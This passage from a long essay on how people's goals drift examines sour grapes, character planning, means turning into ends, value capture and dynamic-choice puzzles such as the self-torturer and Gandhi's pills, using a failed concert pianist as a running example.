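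Elster contrasts sour grapes with character planning. The pianist would be planning her character if she accepted that the auditions were over and set out to become someone who loves teaching, perhaps by watching good teachers at work. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, collects several ways in which Elster thinks the two differ:

- People with sour grapes tend to run down what they can't have, while character planners tend to think better of what they can have.
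- Sour grapes often goes too far. The pianist needed only to stop hoping for a concert career, but she may end up despising concerts.
- Character planners act on a wish about what to want. The fox has no such wish, and something more like a drive moves him.

In character planning, the person intends the change in her wants, so it isn't drift. It is harder to say why character planning is better than sour grapes, since both leave the pianist wanting what she can get.

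### What might be wrong with it

Elster thought that adaptive preferences ("sour grapes") undermine autonomy and that deliberately planned ones ("character planning") need not. Colburn agrees but finds his explanation unsatisfactory. Having causes can't be what makes sour grapes a problem, because character planning has causes too. Being unconscious can't alone be the problem either, because people rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy.

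It also isn't enough that the person wants to have the wants they have. Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman's upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but wishes she did. If she suppressed her reluctance, she would have the wants she wishes to have. But that wish may itself be an adaptation to a society that offered her little else.

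Colburn's own answer is covert influence. An influence on a preference is covert if it has to stay hidden from the person in order to explain the preference. He gives the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience leave their seats wanting ice cream and think they want it because it is nice. If they learned about the advertisements, they might stop wanting ice cream or find another reason to buy it. Either way, the advertisements would no longer fully explain what they did.

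The fox is in the same position. He can't go on believing the grapes are sour once he thinks that he believes it only because he can't reach them. A character planner, however, can know how her want came about. The pianist who set out to love teaching, for example, can say exactly why she did so.

This works well for the fox, because his change rests on a belief about the grapes, but less well for a change in a fundamental preference, which doesn't rest on a belief. Suppose a friend tells the pianist that she stopped wanting to perform only because of the auditions. She might agree and still have no wish to perform, just as the woman who likes the smell of old books could learn where her taste came from and keep it. Colburn would probably say that the pianist's preference now has a different explanation, or that the influence was never covert. But if it was never covert, some lasting, unchosen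 adjustments to blocked options would not be adaptive preferences in his sense.

Luc Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences, while sour grapes doesn't. As Colburn explains the idea, a person with sour grapes changes their ranking of particular things without changing the general reasons behind it, whereas a character planner can change the reasons as well.

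For example, the pianist may insist that she is glad she didn't get the job with the city orchestra. If she still thinks that playing in a great orchestra is the best thing a musician can do, and has nothing against this one, her gladness doesn't fit with her other values. A character planner would have changed her mind about what makes a musical life good.

Colburn sets this proposal aside, citing David Zimmerman's complaint that it concentrates on the content of preferences and misses some important kinds of adaptation. Slow change seems a likely example. Over ten years, the pianist's general views about music could shift along with her views about orchestras, until everything she wants fits together. She would then pass Bovens's test without having planned the change. His test may therefore be better at detecting a sudden change like the fox's than a gradual change in a person's goals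 over many years.

### Whether adaptive preferences are always bad

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences that others dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth acting on. People's tastes in food and work depend heavily on what was available to them. Most people who love the food they grew up with, for example, would have loved different food if they had grown up somewhere else. It would be strange to call all of these tastes defective.

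Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them on reflection. The pianist has good reason to act on her love of teaching, whatever caused it, if she endorses it on reflection, but not if she realizes she is only consoling herself.

One objection is that people may aim very low to avoid disappointment, be perfectly content and still waste their lives. Bruckner rejects this because he thinks what is worth pursuing depends on a person's preferences, not their talents. He acknowledges that it is also hard to say what kind of reflection counts. People can reflect and still endorse something irrational, but if they also had to know everything relevant about the lives they didn't lead, hardly anyone's reflection would count.

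Friedman's example makes this difficulty worse. If a person's circumstances have shaped the values they use to judge their preferences, they may well endorse the preferences that ought to worry us. Bruckner's test still seems right for a pianist with ordinary bad luck in auditions and plenty of other options, but it is much less reassuring for someone whose whole upbringing taught them not to expect anything.

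Colburn and Bruckner may disagree less than they seem to, because Colburn asks whether a person came to a preference independently, while Bruckner asks whether the person should act on it now. Even if the pianist lost her interest in concerts in a way that bypassed her judgement, teaching could still be a sensible choice for her, since regretting how six years of auditions changed her won't bring those years back.

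### Letting go of a blocked goal

The philosophers mostly argue from invented examples, but the psychologists Jochen Brandtstädter and Klaus Rothermund have studied what people do when they can't reach a goal. They distinguish assimilation, in which people try to change their circumstances to fit their goals, from accommodation, in which their goals change to fit their circumstances. A pianist who fails an audition will usually start with assimilation. She practises longer, hires a coach and tries a smaller orchestra. If none of this works, her goal gradually changes through accommodation.

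Brandtstädter and Rothermund describe accommodation as largely unintentional. People can decide to stop going to auditions, but they can't stop wanting to succeed just by deciding that it is hopeless. While the pianist still believes that effort will help, she concentrates on the next audition and dismisses thoughts that would make failure easier to bear. Once she stops believing this, her attention widens, other goals become attractive again, and consoling thoughts that used to seem like excuses start to seem reasonable.

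In their questionnaire research, older adults tended to describe themselves as less stubborn in pursuing goals and more flexible in adjusting them than younger adults did. Poor health and other losses were also less closely linked to depression among people who described themselves as flexible. This suggests that unplanned adjustment can be good for people, particularly when a loss is permanent, but it isn't proof, because people who are less depressed may find it easier to be flexible.

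This research is more relevant to long-term goals than the studies of toasters and photographs, and it suggests that the contrast between sour grapes and character planning is too sharp. The pianist who lets go of performing hasn't planned to, but she isn't necessarily deceiving herself about concerts either. She may still think they are wonderful but no longer mind that she doesn't give them. The same may be true of many people who give up a goal.

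If she has stopped auditioning but would still take a concert career if someone offered it, her plan has changed but her goal has not. Her answers to a questionnaire about flexibility might match those of someone who no longer wants the career, since both could truthfully say that they adjust well to disappointment.

### From art prints to careers

The laboratory effects are small, but they might add up over a career, in which a person makes many choices in the same direction. How much they add up depends on how quickly each one fades. In the second experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, about 60 per cent of a 12-point shift remained after a week. Suppose someone got a new 12-point push every week and kept 60 per cent of the total from each week to the next. The shift would level off at 30 points, and five weeks after the last push less than 3 points would remain. To stay large, the shift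 would need constant renewal, much like the fading habits discussed earlier.

This calculation assumes that the fading continues at the same rate, which nobody has measured. Part of each shift might be permanent, in which case many small choices could eventually add up to a new goal. Careers also differ from experiments in ways that could make the change last. The pianist gets to know her pupils, gains skills and friends, and finds that other people treat her as a teacher. But these are further causes of change, and they would operate even if choosing had no effect of its own. It would be hard to separate their effects from the effect of choosing in a study of real teachers.

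Such a study would also face a worse form of Chen and Risen's problem. Imagine 100 musicians who take up teaching. Half rate the work 8 out of 10, half rate it 4, and no one's rating ever changes. Over ten years, everyone who rates it 4 leaves for another job, so the average rating among the remaining teachers rises from 6 to 8. An observer could easily mistake this rise for evidence that people come to like teaching more as they do it.

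Researchers can't randomly assign people to careers, but governments sometimes do something similar when they conscript people into the army. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary written after the failed replication of induced compliance, uses studies of conscription and fraternity hazing as evidence from outside the laboratory. If a lottery decides who serves, conscripts and those not called up should have had similar goals beforehand, so a lasting difference in their goals would be hard to attribute to selection. But conscripts didn't choose the army, so a difference could show how people adjust to a life they have to lead without showing whether choosing that life would have changed them more.

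## How means turn into ends

The pianist started teaching to pay for her practice time, and by thirty-five she valued teaching for its own sake. Her goal may have changed without her losing any options or justifying any choices. Philosophers have long thought that people can come to love something they first wanted only for what it brought them.

### Money, virtue and association

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill gave the love of money as an example of a means becoming an end. He thought that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of pebbles, and that people want it for what it buys. But they associate it so strongly with everything else they want that some come to want money itself. Their desire to own it is often stronger than their desire to spend it, and can keep growing while they lose interest in what it could buy.

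Mill thought that people come to love virtue in the same way. A child might tell the truth at first only to avoid trouble. After enough praise for honesty and scolding for lying, the thought of lying becomes unpleasant in itself, and the child wants to be honest even when nobody would find out about a lie. Mill was glad that people work like this, because he thought life would otherwise offer very few sources of happiness.

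Mill needed the idea that means can become ends to defend his claim that happiness is the only thing people want as an end. People who love money or virtue for its own sake look like counterexamples. Mill replied that money or virtue has become part of their happiness, as music is for a music lover. G. E. Moore objected in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* that this contradicts Mill's own definition of happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, since money is neither.

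Moore's objection is good, but the psychological claim doesn't depend on Mill's theory of happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick points out that people have given up their lives for fame after death without imagining they would be there to enjoy it. He adds that even if all desires had begun as desires for pleasure, this wouldn't show what people want now. Association could therefore explain how a miser came to love money, even if the miser now loves it more than pleasure.

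Some psychologists hold a similar view, called means-ends fusion theory. As *The impact of enterprise digital transformation on employees’ intrinsic motivation* summarises it, people become more motivated to do an activity for its own sake when they associate it with one of their goals, especially an important one. If so, the pianist's wish to perform may have made the lessons that paid for her practice more attractive, and so helped teaching replace performing as her goal. But the theory also requires the goal to be active, so it doesn't obviously explain why she would still want to teach after she stopped wanting to perform.

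### Motives that outlive their origins

Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then persist without it, which he called functional autonomy. One of his examples is a man who goes to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after becoming a rich banker. Another is a student who picks a course because it meets at a convenient hour and stays absorbed in the subject for life. Many psychologists of Allport's time instead traced all adult motives back to a few instincts. William McDougall, for instance, attributed a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac to the parental instinct.

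McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of this idea. He argued that if practising a skill could turn it into a motive, people should feel an ever stronger urge to walk and get dressed, since they have practised these more than almost anything else. Allport answered that only unfinished skills and tasks motivate people. A toddler who is learning to walk does it for its own sake, and a new driver is eager to drive. Once the skill is automatic, they use it only to get somewhere. But nobody finishes learning about art, science or love, so these can hold a person's interest for life.

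Teaching seems to belong with art and science, since each pupil brings new difficulties. Allport's account implies that if the pianist's lessons became completely routine, she would stop wanting to give them for their own sake. On Mill's account, she might still love them as long as they kept their pleasant associations. A study of teachers could test which account is right, though it would have to separate the effects of boredom from those of tiredness and low pay.

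Allport's evidence is mixed. He cites rats that learned a task when hungry and often went on performing it when full, and factory workers who kept up a faster pace after their employer withdrew the incentives for it. Both behaviors could be habits. He also notes that people tend to be interested in what they do well, but they probably also get good at what already interests them. The banker and the student are more convincing examples of new ends, but they are only anecdotes.

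### Why it can help to want the means

Sidgwick uses a game to show why people might be better off wanting something they didn't originally care about. Before a game starts, an ordinary player wants the pleasant excitement of the contest and has no particular desire to win. But the contest is exciting only for someone trying to win, and once it is under way the player comes to want victory quite badly. A player who kept thinking about their own enjoyment would enjoy the game less.

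In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly adapt the example to someone who plays football for company or exercise, and whose wish to score can guide actions that those original values could not. A player with the ball can't work out whether passing or shooting would do more for their health at seventy, but they can see at once whether the ball went in. Wanting to score guides their next move and keeps them running, which is good for them.

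Similarly, the pianist's wish for a good life in music is little help when a nine-year-old pupil can't count a dotted rhythm. If she wants the pupil to get that rhythm right, she knows what to try and can hear whether it worked. Replacing the original value with a nearer aim helps as long as pursuing the aim also serves the value. The two can conflict, as when a footballer plays on with an injured knee in order to win.

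Sidgwick calls the desire to win "transient", so it doesn't count as drift. In his other example the change could last. A man who finds his life dull takes up scientific or socially useful work just to have something to do. He finds it irksome at first, but soon, as he foresaw, he comes to care about what the work is meant to achieve. If he took it up in order to care about something, he was planning his character. But if he only wanted to fill his days, his new goal came about by drift, even though he predicted it.

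### When a measure takes over

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, is concerned with people who take over a simplified measure of what they value. Value capture, as he defines it, has three parts:

- A person has rich or subtle values, or is still working them out.
- The person's surroundings, often an institution, offer a simplified version of those values, such as a score.
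- The person adopts this version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

His main case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings published by the magazine *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, schools had different missions. Some specialised in academic research, some prepared students for corporate law, and some aimed to serve their local community. Applicants read about the schools, visited them and talked to people, and the differences often made them think about what they wanted from a legal career.

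The rankings let applicants skip that thinking. They depend mostly on the grades and test scores of new students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that concentrated on serving local people therefore tended to fall in the rankings, and then lost donations and applicants. Most schools eventually gave up their distinctive missions. Nguyen points out that administrators may have kept their old values and given in to pressure, which would mean they changed their plans but not their goals.

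He thinks the effect on students went deeper, because Espeland and Sauder found that most of them seemed to care about the rankings directly. *Rating the Rankings*, a 2009 article in the magazine *Contexts*, quotes a second-year law student who, when asked what "prestigious" meant, named the *US News* rankings and said, "It's the only way to go." But the student also said that a school's prestige can help a lawyer at every stage of a career, which is a good reason to care about rank as a means.

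Nguyen contrasts captured students with an applicant who wants to work for immigration reform. This applicant pays attention to school rankings because a well-known school would give her influence, but she would accept a lower-ranked school that taught her more about activism. We could test whether other applicants were captured by offering them a higher-ranked school that would teach them less of what they wanted to learn and wouldn't lead to a better job. Those who still chose it would probably want the rank for its own sake.

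People like measures of this kind for some of the same reasons they like games. A score makes it clear what to aim for and whether they have succeeded, and it is easy to explain to others. Unlike a football match, which ends after ninety minutes, a ranking can occupy someone for a whole career.

Nguyen's main worry is that people can't adjust an institution's measure to suit themselves. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to climb ever harder routes, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He flourished once he began to look for elegant routes and climb them with as much control as possible. If the difficulty scale had captured him, he would have stayed miserable or given up. His career shows that capture can be reversed. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, he became so bored with what he was writing that he nearly left philosophy after ten years, but he stopped following the metrics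 and let his curiosity guide him.

Capture can be hard to detect because people may keep describing their values the same way. Nguyen imagines an academic who always says they care about truth and understanding, but who comes to judge their articles by their citation counts. He calls this "application capture". It isn't clear that the academic's goal has changed. Suppose they discover that their most cited article is wrong. If this upsets them and they publish a correction, they still want the truth and had only chosen a poor measure of it. If they are content as long as the citations keep coming, citations have probably become the goal.

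### Wanting something to want

So far the new ends have mostly been by-products. The philosopher David Schmidtz, in *Choosing Ends*, describes people who set out to acquire them. He distinguishes four kinds of ends:

- People pursue a *final* end for its own sake, as when someone runs two miles just to be out running.
- They pursue an *instrumental* end for its results, as when someone runs to be healthy.
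- A *constitutive* end is a way of doing something else. For someone who wants exercise, running two miles doesn't lead to exercise but is exercise.
- A *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery, is the end of acquiring other ends. A teenager who wants to settle on a career has one.

In Schmidtz's main example, a teenager called Kate wants a career but doesn't know which one. She settles on surgery and comes to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz argues that surgery need not still be a means for her just because she chose it in order to have a career, since people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But she stops wanting to find a career only when she has found one, so losing that desire doesn't take away any reason to be a surgeon.

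Schmidtz also imagines that Kate's husband dies in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him only as a means of having someone to live for, she should now look for a replacement. She can't, because she loves him in particular. The case is invented, but it is true to how people grieve, and it makes it hard to believe that anything chosen as a means must remain one.

Kate sets out to acquire a career goal, so she hasn't drifted. But Schmidtz accepts that people also get used to aiming at something without realising it, and he thinks the resulting goal can still be rational in a sense if it served an end they already had. For example, the pianist might have had little to live for after several failed auditions, and teaching might have given her something to live for even though she wasn't looking for it.

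A person can be completely satisfied with an end and still have less to live for than they could have had. Schmidtz gives the example of a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the ability to care about anything else.

### What happens to the original end

When teaching becomes an end for the pianist, her original goal of performing may survive or disappear:

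- **Both ends survive.** She still wants to perform, and lessons still pay for her practice, but she would now teach even if she didn't need the money.
- **The new end replaces the old one.** She wants to teach and no longer wants to perform.
- **The new end persists after it has stopped serving the old one.** She still wants to perform, but her lessons now take up the hours she needs for practice, and she won't give them up.

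All of these count as drift if the change lasts and nothing she did was meant to cause it. When she keeps both ends, she has gained a long-term goal without losing one. She is most likely to notice the change when her lessons start to interfere with her practice, because she has to choose between them.

Some similar cases are not unplanned changes of goal. If she goes on teaching because she wrongly believes that it still pays for her practice, her goal hasn't changed. Someone who buys a step counter to keep an eye on their health, and years later cares only about the count, has drifted, but someone who buys one in order to start caring about steps has planned the change. Nguyen also includes people who adopt a ready-made measure before they have worked out their own values. An eighteen-year-old who does this has formed a goal, but may not have had an earlier one to change.

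### Telling an end from a habit

If the pianist inherits enough money to live on and still teaches every Saturday, she may be doing it only out of habit. Mill says that people can keep doing from habit what they no longer want for itself. Allport mentions rats that, for a time, kept taking a long and difficult path to a goal after they had learned an easy one, presumably without having come to like the long path.

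We would learn more from seeing what she does when her routine breaks down. If her teaching room floods and she teaches only from habit, she will probably not teach that Saturday. If she wants to teach, she will phone around for another room, perhaps at some expense. If a pupil stops improving, a teacher who acts from habit can give the same lesson again, but one who wants the pupil to learn will try something different.

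Even if she finds another room, teaching could still be a means to something other than money, such as company. We could check this by seeing whether she still looks for pupils after making plenty of friends in a choir. No single test can rule out every further purpose, but if she still went out of her way to teach a year after losing the room, with neither the old routine nor any need for the fees, that would be good evidence that teaching had become an end in itself.

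## How small reasonable choices add up to a different plan

A person can keep the same goals and still end up living by a different plan. At thirty-five the pianist might still want above all to perform, but spend her week teaching because a series of sensible choices led her there. Ullmann-Margalit's drifters don't see that any of their steps is big, but even someone who sees where the steps lead can find it hard to say which one to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), an entry on making choices over time, describes several such situations, and in many of them the person's preferences never change.

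### Options that cannot be ranked

Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good either. In one of the entry's examples, Kay can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. If they were equally good, a seventh day at the beach would make the holiday better than the course, but for Kay it doesn't.

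Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, uses the biblical story of Abraham to show how such options can cause trouble. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him. Broome assumes that obeying God and saving Isaac are too different to weigh against each other. The story can end in three ways:

- Abraham refuses to set out, and Isaac lives.
- Abraham sets out but turns back at the foot of the mountain. Isaac lives, but the journey has badly damaged the trust between them.
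- Abraham sacrifices Isaac.

Staying home is clearly better than setting out and turning back, but Abraham can't rank either of them against sacrificing Isaac. At home he has to choose between staying and sacrificing Isaac, so he may set out. At the foot of the mountain it is too late to stay home, and he may turn back rather than sacrifice Isaac. Each choice is permissible, but together they leave him with a worse ending than staying home, even though he cares about God and Isaac exactly as much as he did when he set out.

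*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal study of choice over time, distinguishes losses that an agent's preferences make unavoidable from losses that they only allow. Abraham's preferences only allowed his loss, since he could just as reasonably have stayed at home. They explain how he could end up at the foot of the mountain with a frightened son, but not why he did. Perhaps he was thinking mostly of God's command when he was at home, and mostly of Isaac once he reached the mountain.

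A musician who can't rank performing against teaching could make the same mistake. She turns down a well-paid teaching post at a conservatoire to go on tour. Six months later she leaves the tour to teach, but the conservatoire has hired someone else, so she takes an ordinary school job.

Broome has given three answers to whether such a person goes wrong. In 2001 he thought not, though he expected people's intentions to persist, which would usually protect them. By 2013 he thought it irrational to drop an intention without reconsidering it. That requirement wouldn't help Abraham, who has presumably reconsidered his intention on the way. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2021), Broome argues that the best explanation of such cases is that "better" is a vague word, like "red".

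On this view, it may be indefinite whether the tour is better than the conservatoire post. But however we make "better" precise, the musician made a mistake. If the tour is at least as good as the conservatoire post, it is better than the school job, and she shouldn't have left the tour. If the conservatoire post is better than the tour, she should have accepted the post. This seems the best of Broome's answers, because it explains how someone can look back on two defensible choices and rightly feel that something went wrong. It also implies that she should be more inclined to stay on tour than she was to join it, because the school job is worse than the post she turned down.

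The philosopher Ruth Chang offers another solution. She thinks people can make an option more valuable to themselves by committing to it, so the musician could have made the tour the better choice that way. Broome replies that people often choose without committing themselves, and that even a value someone has created may be hard to weigh against other values.

### Effects too small to notice

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down again. Before each decision he can try out all the settings, so he knows from the first week how the highest ones feel.

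At setting 0, he prefers moving to 1 over staying, because 1 feels the same and pays $10,000. He then prefers 2 to 1 for the same reason, and so on at each setting. If he always acts on these preferences, he reaches 1,000 after about nineteen years. He then has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

He prefers setting 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. His preferences are therefore intransitive, which means they don't form a ranking from best to worst. Whichever setting he picks, he likes another one better. This can all be true without his preferences changing at any point in the nineteen years.

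Suppose the pianist starts with no pupils. Each new pupil takes half an hour a week from her practice and pays £1,000 a year, and nobody can hear the difference half an hour's practice makes to her playing. By the time she has forty pupils, she teaches twenty hours a week, and everyone can hear that she is no longer good enough for a concert career. Unlike the man with the device, she can go back. But dropping one pupil would cost her £1,000 a year and make no audible difference, so she has the same reason to keep each pupil as she had to accept them.

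*The Self-Torturer*, a chapter of the book *Paradox Lost*, argues that not every step is reasonable, because an increase in pain too small to notice can still outweigh the benefit of $10,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the pain at setting n is as bad for the man as losing 20 × n² dollars. Moving from 100 to 101 then adds pain as bad as losing about $4,000, so the $10,000 is worth taking. Moving from 400 to 401 adds pain as bad as losing about $16,000, so it is not. He should stop at 250, where he has earned $2.5 million and his pain is as bad as losing $1.25 million.

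Although settings 400 and 401 feel the same to him, he can look for evidence of this extra harm by comparing 400 with 500, which presumably feel different. With these numbers, the hundred steps between them bring him $1 million and do $1.8 million worth of harm, so at least some of the steps must do him more harm than good. The pianist could likewise compare recordings she made ten pupils apart. This argument is convincing if the harm of pain adds up in this way, which not everyone accepts.

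Others accept that the man's preferences are circular. *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (Andreou, 2015) discusses Duncan MacIntosh's view that such a man should go all the way to 1,000, because wherever he stops, he would prefer the next setting. Andreou disagrees. In later work she argues that people judge options individually, for instance as acceptable or terrible, as well as comparing them. A man with circular preferences can therefore still have good reason to stop while his life is acceptable.

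### One more year

In *Humans are not agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a person who doesn't want to live past a hundred. But every year they want to live until the next year, and they will predictably keep wanting this for as long as they live. The two wishes conflict even if neither changes. If the person always acts on the yearly wish and medicine allows it, they will live forever. If they stick to the long-term wish, they will at some point have to refuse a year they want.

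We could try to find out which wish the person would rather act on. Armstrong thinks people often have no settled view about this, and that whoever raises the question can influence the answer. He imagines that the person will meet one of two philosophers, one who recommends following long-term preferences and one who recommends following short-term ones. Whichever the person meets first will persuade them for good. Armstrong is concerned with AI systems that must serve people's preferences but can also shape them. The example is troubling even without AI, because a chance meeting could determine which plan a person lives by.

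Similarly, the pianist might intend at thirty to return to performing before she is forty, but each summer want one more year of regular income. She needn't be weak-willed to want this, because a year's income is a real benefit and at thirty-one she still has plenty of time.

Her problem would be different if she gave too much weight to whatever was closest. Suppose she divides a reward's value by one plus the number of days until she gets it. A free evening is worth 6 to her, and practising instead would bring her 10 at a rehearsal two days later. Four days before that evening, the free time counts for 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 and the practice for 10 ÷ 7 = 1.4, so she plans to practise. When the evening comes, they count for 6 and 3.3, so she takes it off. Her ranking has reversed, although she has applied the same rule throughout. When she thinks about next week, she again plans to practise. The Stanford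 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes people who fail to save for retirement in this way, although they want to save throughout their lives.

### Sticking to the plan

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with such problems. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether they will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts their own later choices and allows for them. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and keeps to it even when they would later prefer something else.

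A naive Abraham may set out meaning to obey and then turn back. A sophisticated Abraham expects that he would turn back, so he stays at home. A resolute Abraham goes through with the sacrifice. The sophisticated and the resolute Abraham both avoid setting out and then turning back, but it is hard to believe that having set out that morning could give anyone a reason to kill their child. This may be a reason to doubt Broome's assumption that the options were incommensurable.

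Resolute choice looks much better for the man with the device. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen argue that a rational person follows whichever way of deciding serves them best overall, even if it sometimes requires an act that is not the best one available. If the man decides in advance to stop at 250 and does so, he gets $2.5 million and moderate pain, instead of the $10 million and agony he would get by always taking the better of two neighbouring settings.

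The same argument has a strange result in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you will have nothing to gain by drinking. Knowing this, you may be unable to form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen think that you should plan to drink the toxin and then drink it, which many philosophers find absurd. Michael Bratman also thinks that rational people stick to their plans, but he gives weight to whether they would later regret abandoning them. Few people would regret not drinking the toxin, whereas the man would regret going to 1,000.

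Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that the person needs a plan with a fixed stopping point. They compare the man's aim of avoiding extreme pain to the aim of writing a good book. No single hour of work is essential to the book, and in many of those hours the writer would rather do something else, but a writer who always did something else would never finish. They think the writer only has to pass up the more attractive option often enough. This seems right about the pianist's practice, since she doesn't have to practice every evening. But she can't use this standard to tell when she is about to take one pupil too many.

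People who don't trust themselves can get outside help, such as by joining a pension scheme that penalizes early withdrawals or promising a friend to save. Robert Nozick suggested letting a single act stand for all the others like it. If the pianist came to see taking an eleventh pupil as giving up performing altogether, she might turn that pupil away, even though one more pupil wouldn't noticeably harm her playing.

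### Judging a plan as a whole

Luca Ferrero argues that many activities make sense only over their whole length, so a person has to keep the whole activity in mind while doing each part. Training for a concert career seems to be one of them, since hardly anyone would play scales for an hour for its own sake. If so, we might criticise someone's plan even if we can't fault any of their choices.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* argues against this for options that people can't rank. Suppose a musician can't rank a teaching post against an orchestral post, and still couldn't if either were slightly better. Last month she turned down a slightly improved version of the teaching post for the orchestral post. Today she can keep the orchestral post or switch to the teaching post without the improvement. If we judge her choices as a whole, she should keep the orchestral post, because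 switching would leave her with a worse teaching post than the one she turned down.

Suppose instead that last month she chose the ordinary teaching post over a slightly better orchestral post, and today she can switch to the ordinary orchestral post. By the same reasoning, she should stay in teaching. Yet in both cases she is choosing between the same two posts today. If only the merits of those posts matter, she can't have a reason to prefer one in the first case and the other in the second. Letting an option she no longer has affect her choice would be like sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. The paper concludes that switching is no less rational than staying, even when she knows that switching will leave her worse off than she could have been.

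The conclusion is harder to accept for a career than for a cup of tea. If Velleman is right that later events can give meaning to earlier struggles, the musician may have good reason to want her months in the orchestra to lead somewhere. This could be consistent with the paper's argument, since staying would then have an advantage today that switching lacks. The best defence of judging a plan as a whole may therefore be that people care about how their lives fit together, as well as about each job.

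### Remembering earlier rankings

The man with the device can't keep to his plan of stopping at 250 if he forgets it. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper makes the stronger claim that having a genuine preference requires remembering one's earlier rankings.

Piper compares two people, Winifred and Rex, who choose between three options, two at a time. Suppose the options are careers. Both choose performing over teaching, and then teaching over office work. When Winifred chooses between performing and office work, she remembers her first two choices and can work out that performing comes first. Rex has forgotten his first two choices and chooses office work.

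Rex's choices go in a circle. If he prefers office work to performing and performing to teaching, he should prefer office work to teaching, but he chose teaching over office work. The same reasoning puts every career above every other. Piper concludes that Rex hasn't ranked the careers, because ranking them requires both the idea of one thing ranking above another and a memory of how he ranked them before.

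An agent that forgets its past choices can lose money by repeating them. Piper's *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* (2014) discusses an example from 1955 in which Mr S prefers being a full professor on $5,000 to being an associate professor on $5,500, and prefers that to being an assistant professor on $6,000. But he prefers the assistant's job to the full professor's, because the difference in salary is larger. A corrupt head of department can therefore charge him a bribe for each move and bring him back to the job he started with. Frederick Schick's solution is for Mr S to look back, notice the pattern and refuse to continue. McClennen's is for him to make a choice and resolve to keep to it. Both solutions rely on memory, so if Mr S forgets every bribe, he may go on paying until he runs out of money.

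But forgetting needn't make someone's choices go in a circle. A woman with amnesia who remembers none of her past choices could still choose performing over teaching, teaching over office work, and performing over office work whenever anyone asks, because she loves music and hates offices. It would be odd to deny that she prefers performing. Likewise, the woman who likes the smell of old books doesn't have to remember the last time she compared it with Chanel No. 5 to have a preference between them.

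Piper allows that someone who forgets can still rank the two options in front of them. Memory seems necessary for checking whether today's ranking fits with earlier ones, not for having preferences at all. Clyde, another of Piper's characters, has priorities that change from moment to moment, and he can't compare his present ones with his past ones. Piper says he might have some short-lived preferences but wouldn't know it. The woman with amnesia has lasting preferences, but she wouldn't know if they changed.

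Quinn's man poses the opposite problem, because he remembers everything and still prefers each setting to the one before. Piper would have to say that at least one of these preferences isn't genuine. Piper quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who found that when he considered three of his own circular preferences together, at least one was not a preference, or no longer was one. The same could plausibly happen with three careers, but Quinn's man can consider all his preferences together and still want the next $10,000.

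Rex may instead have changed his mind before the third choice. As the psychologist Amos Tversky pointed out in a remark Piper quotes, we can always explain circular choices this way unless the person makes them repeatedly. So if we knew only which careers Rex chose, we couldn't tell whether he had forgotten what he wanted or had come to want something else.

### When each step changes the values

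*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Alexander, 2012) gives an example in which the person's values change with every step. Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. But suppose someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity, and then he gets the same offer again.

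The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, with 95 per cent of his reluctance left. But it is the 95-per-cent Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about peace. If he is also willing to lose five points, he will go down to 90, and the 90-per-cent Gandhi may then go down to 85. If this continues for a hundred pills, Gandhi will have $100 million and no reluctance to murder anyone.

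This depends on each Gandhi being as willing to change as the last. If each were willing to lose only half as much as the one before, Gandhi would lose 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, and would always stay above 90. Small changes in values therefore don't have to add up to a large one, but they do when each change leaves the person just as willing to accept the next.

Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to set a limit while he still wants one. He could give a friend his most valuable possessions and tell the friend to destroy them if Gandhi takes more than five pills. He has to do this early, because once he is down to 95 per cent, he would rather set the limit at 90.

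Gandhi chooses to take each pill knowing what it does, but he does it for the money, not to care less about peace. The change in his values therefore counts as drift, as it did for the man who had a child despite expecting to become boring. Gandhi also never chose to become a murderer, and before the first pill he would have refused an offer of all hundred at once.

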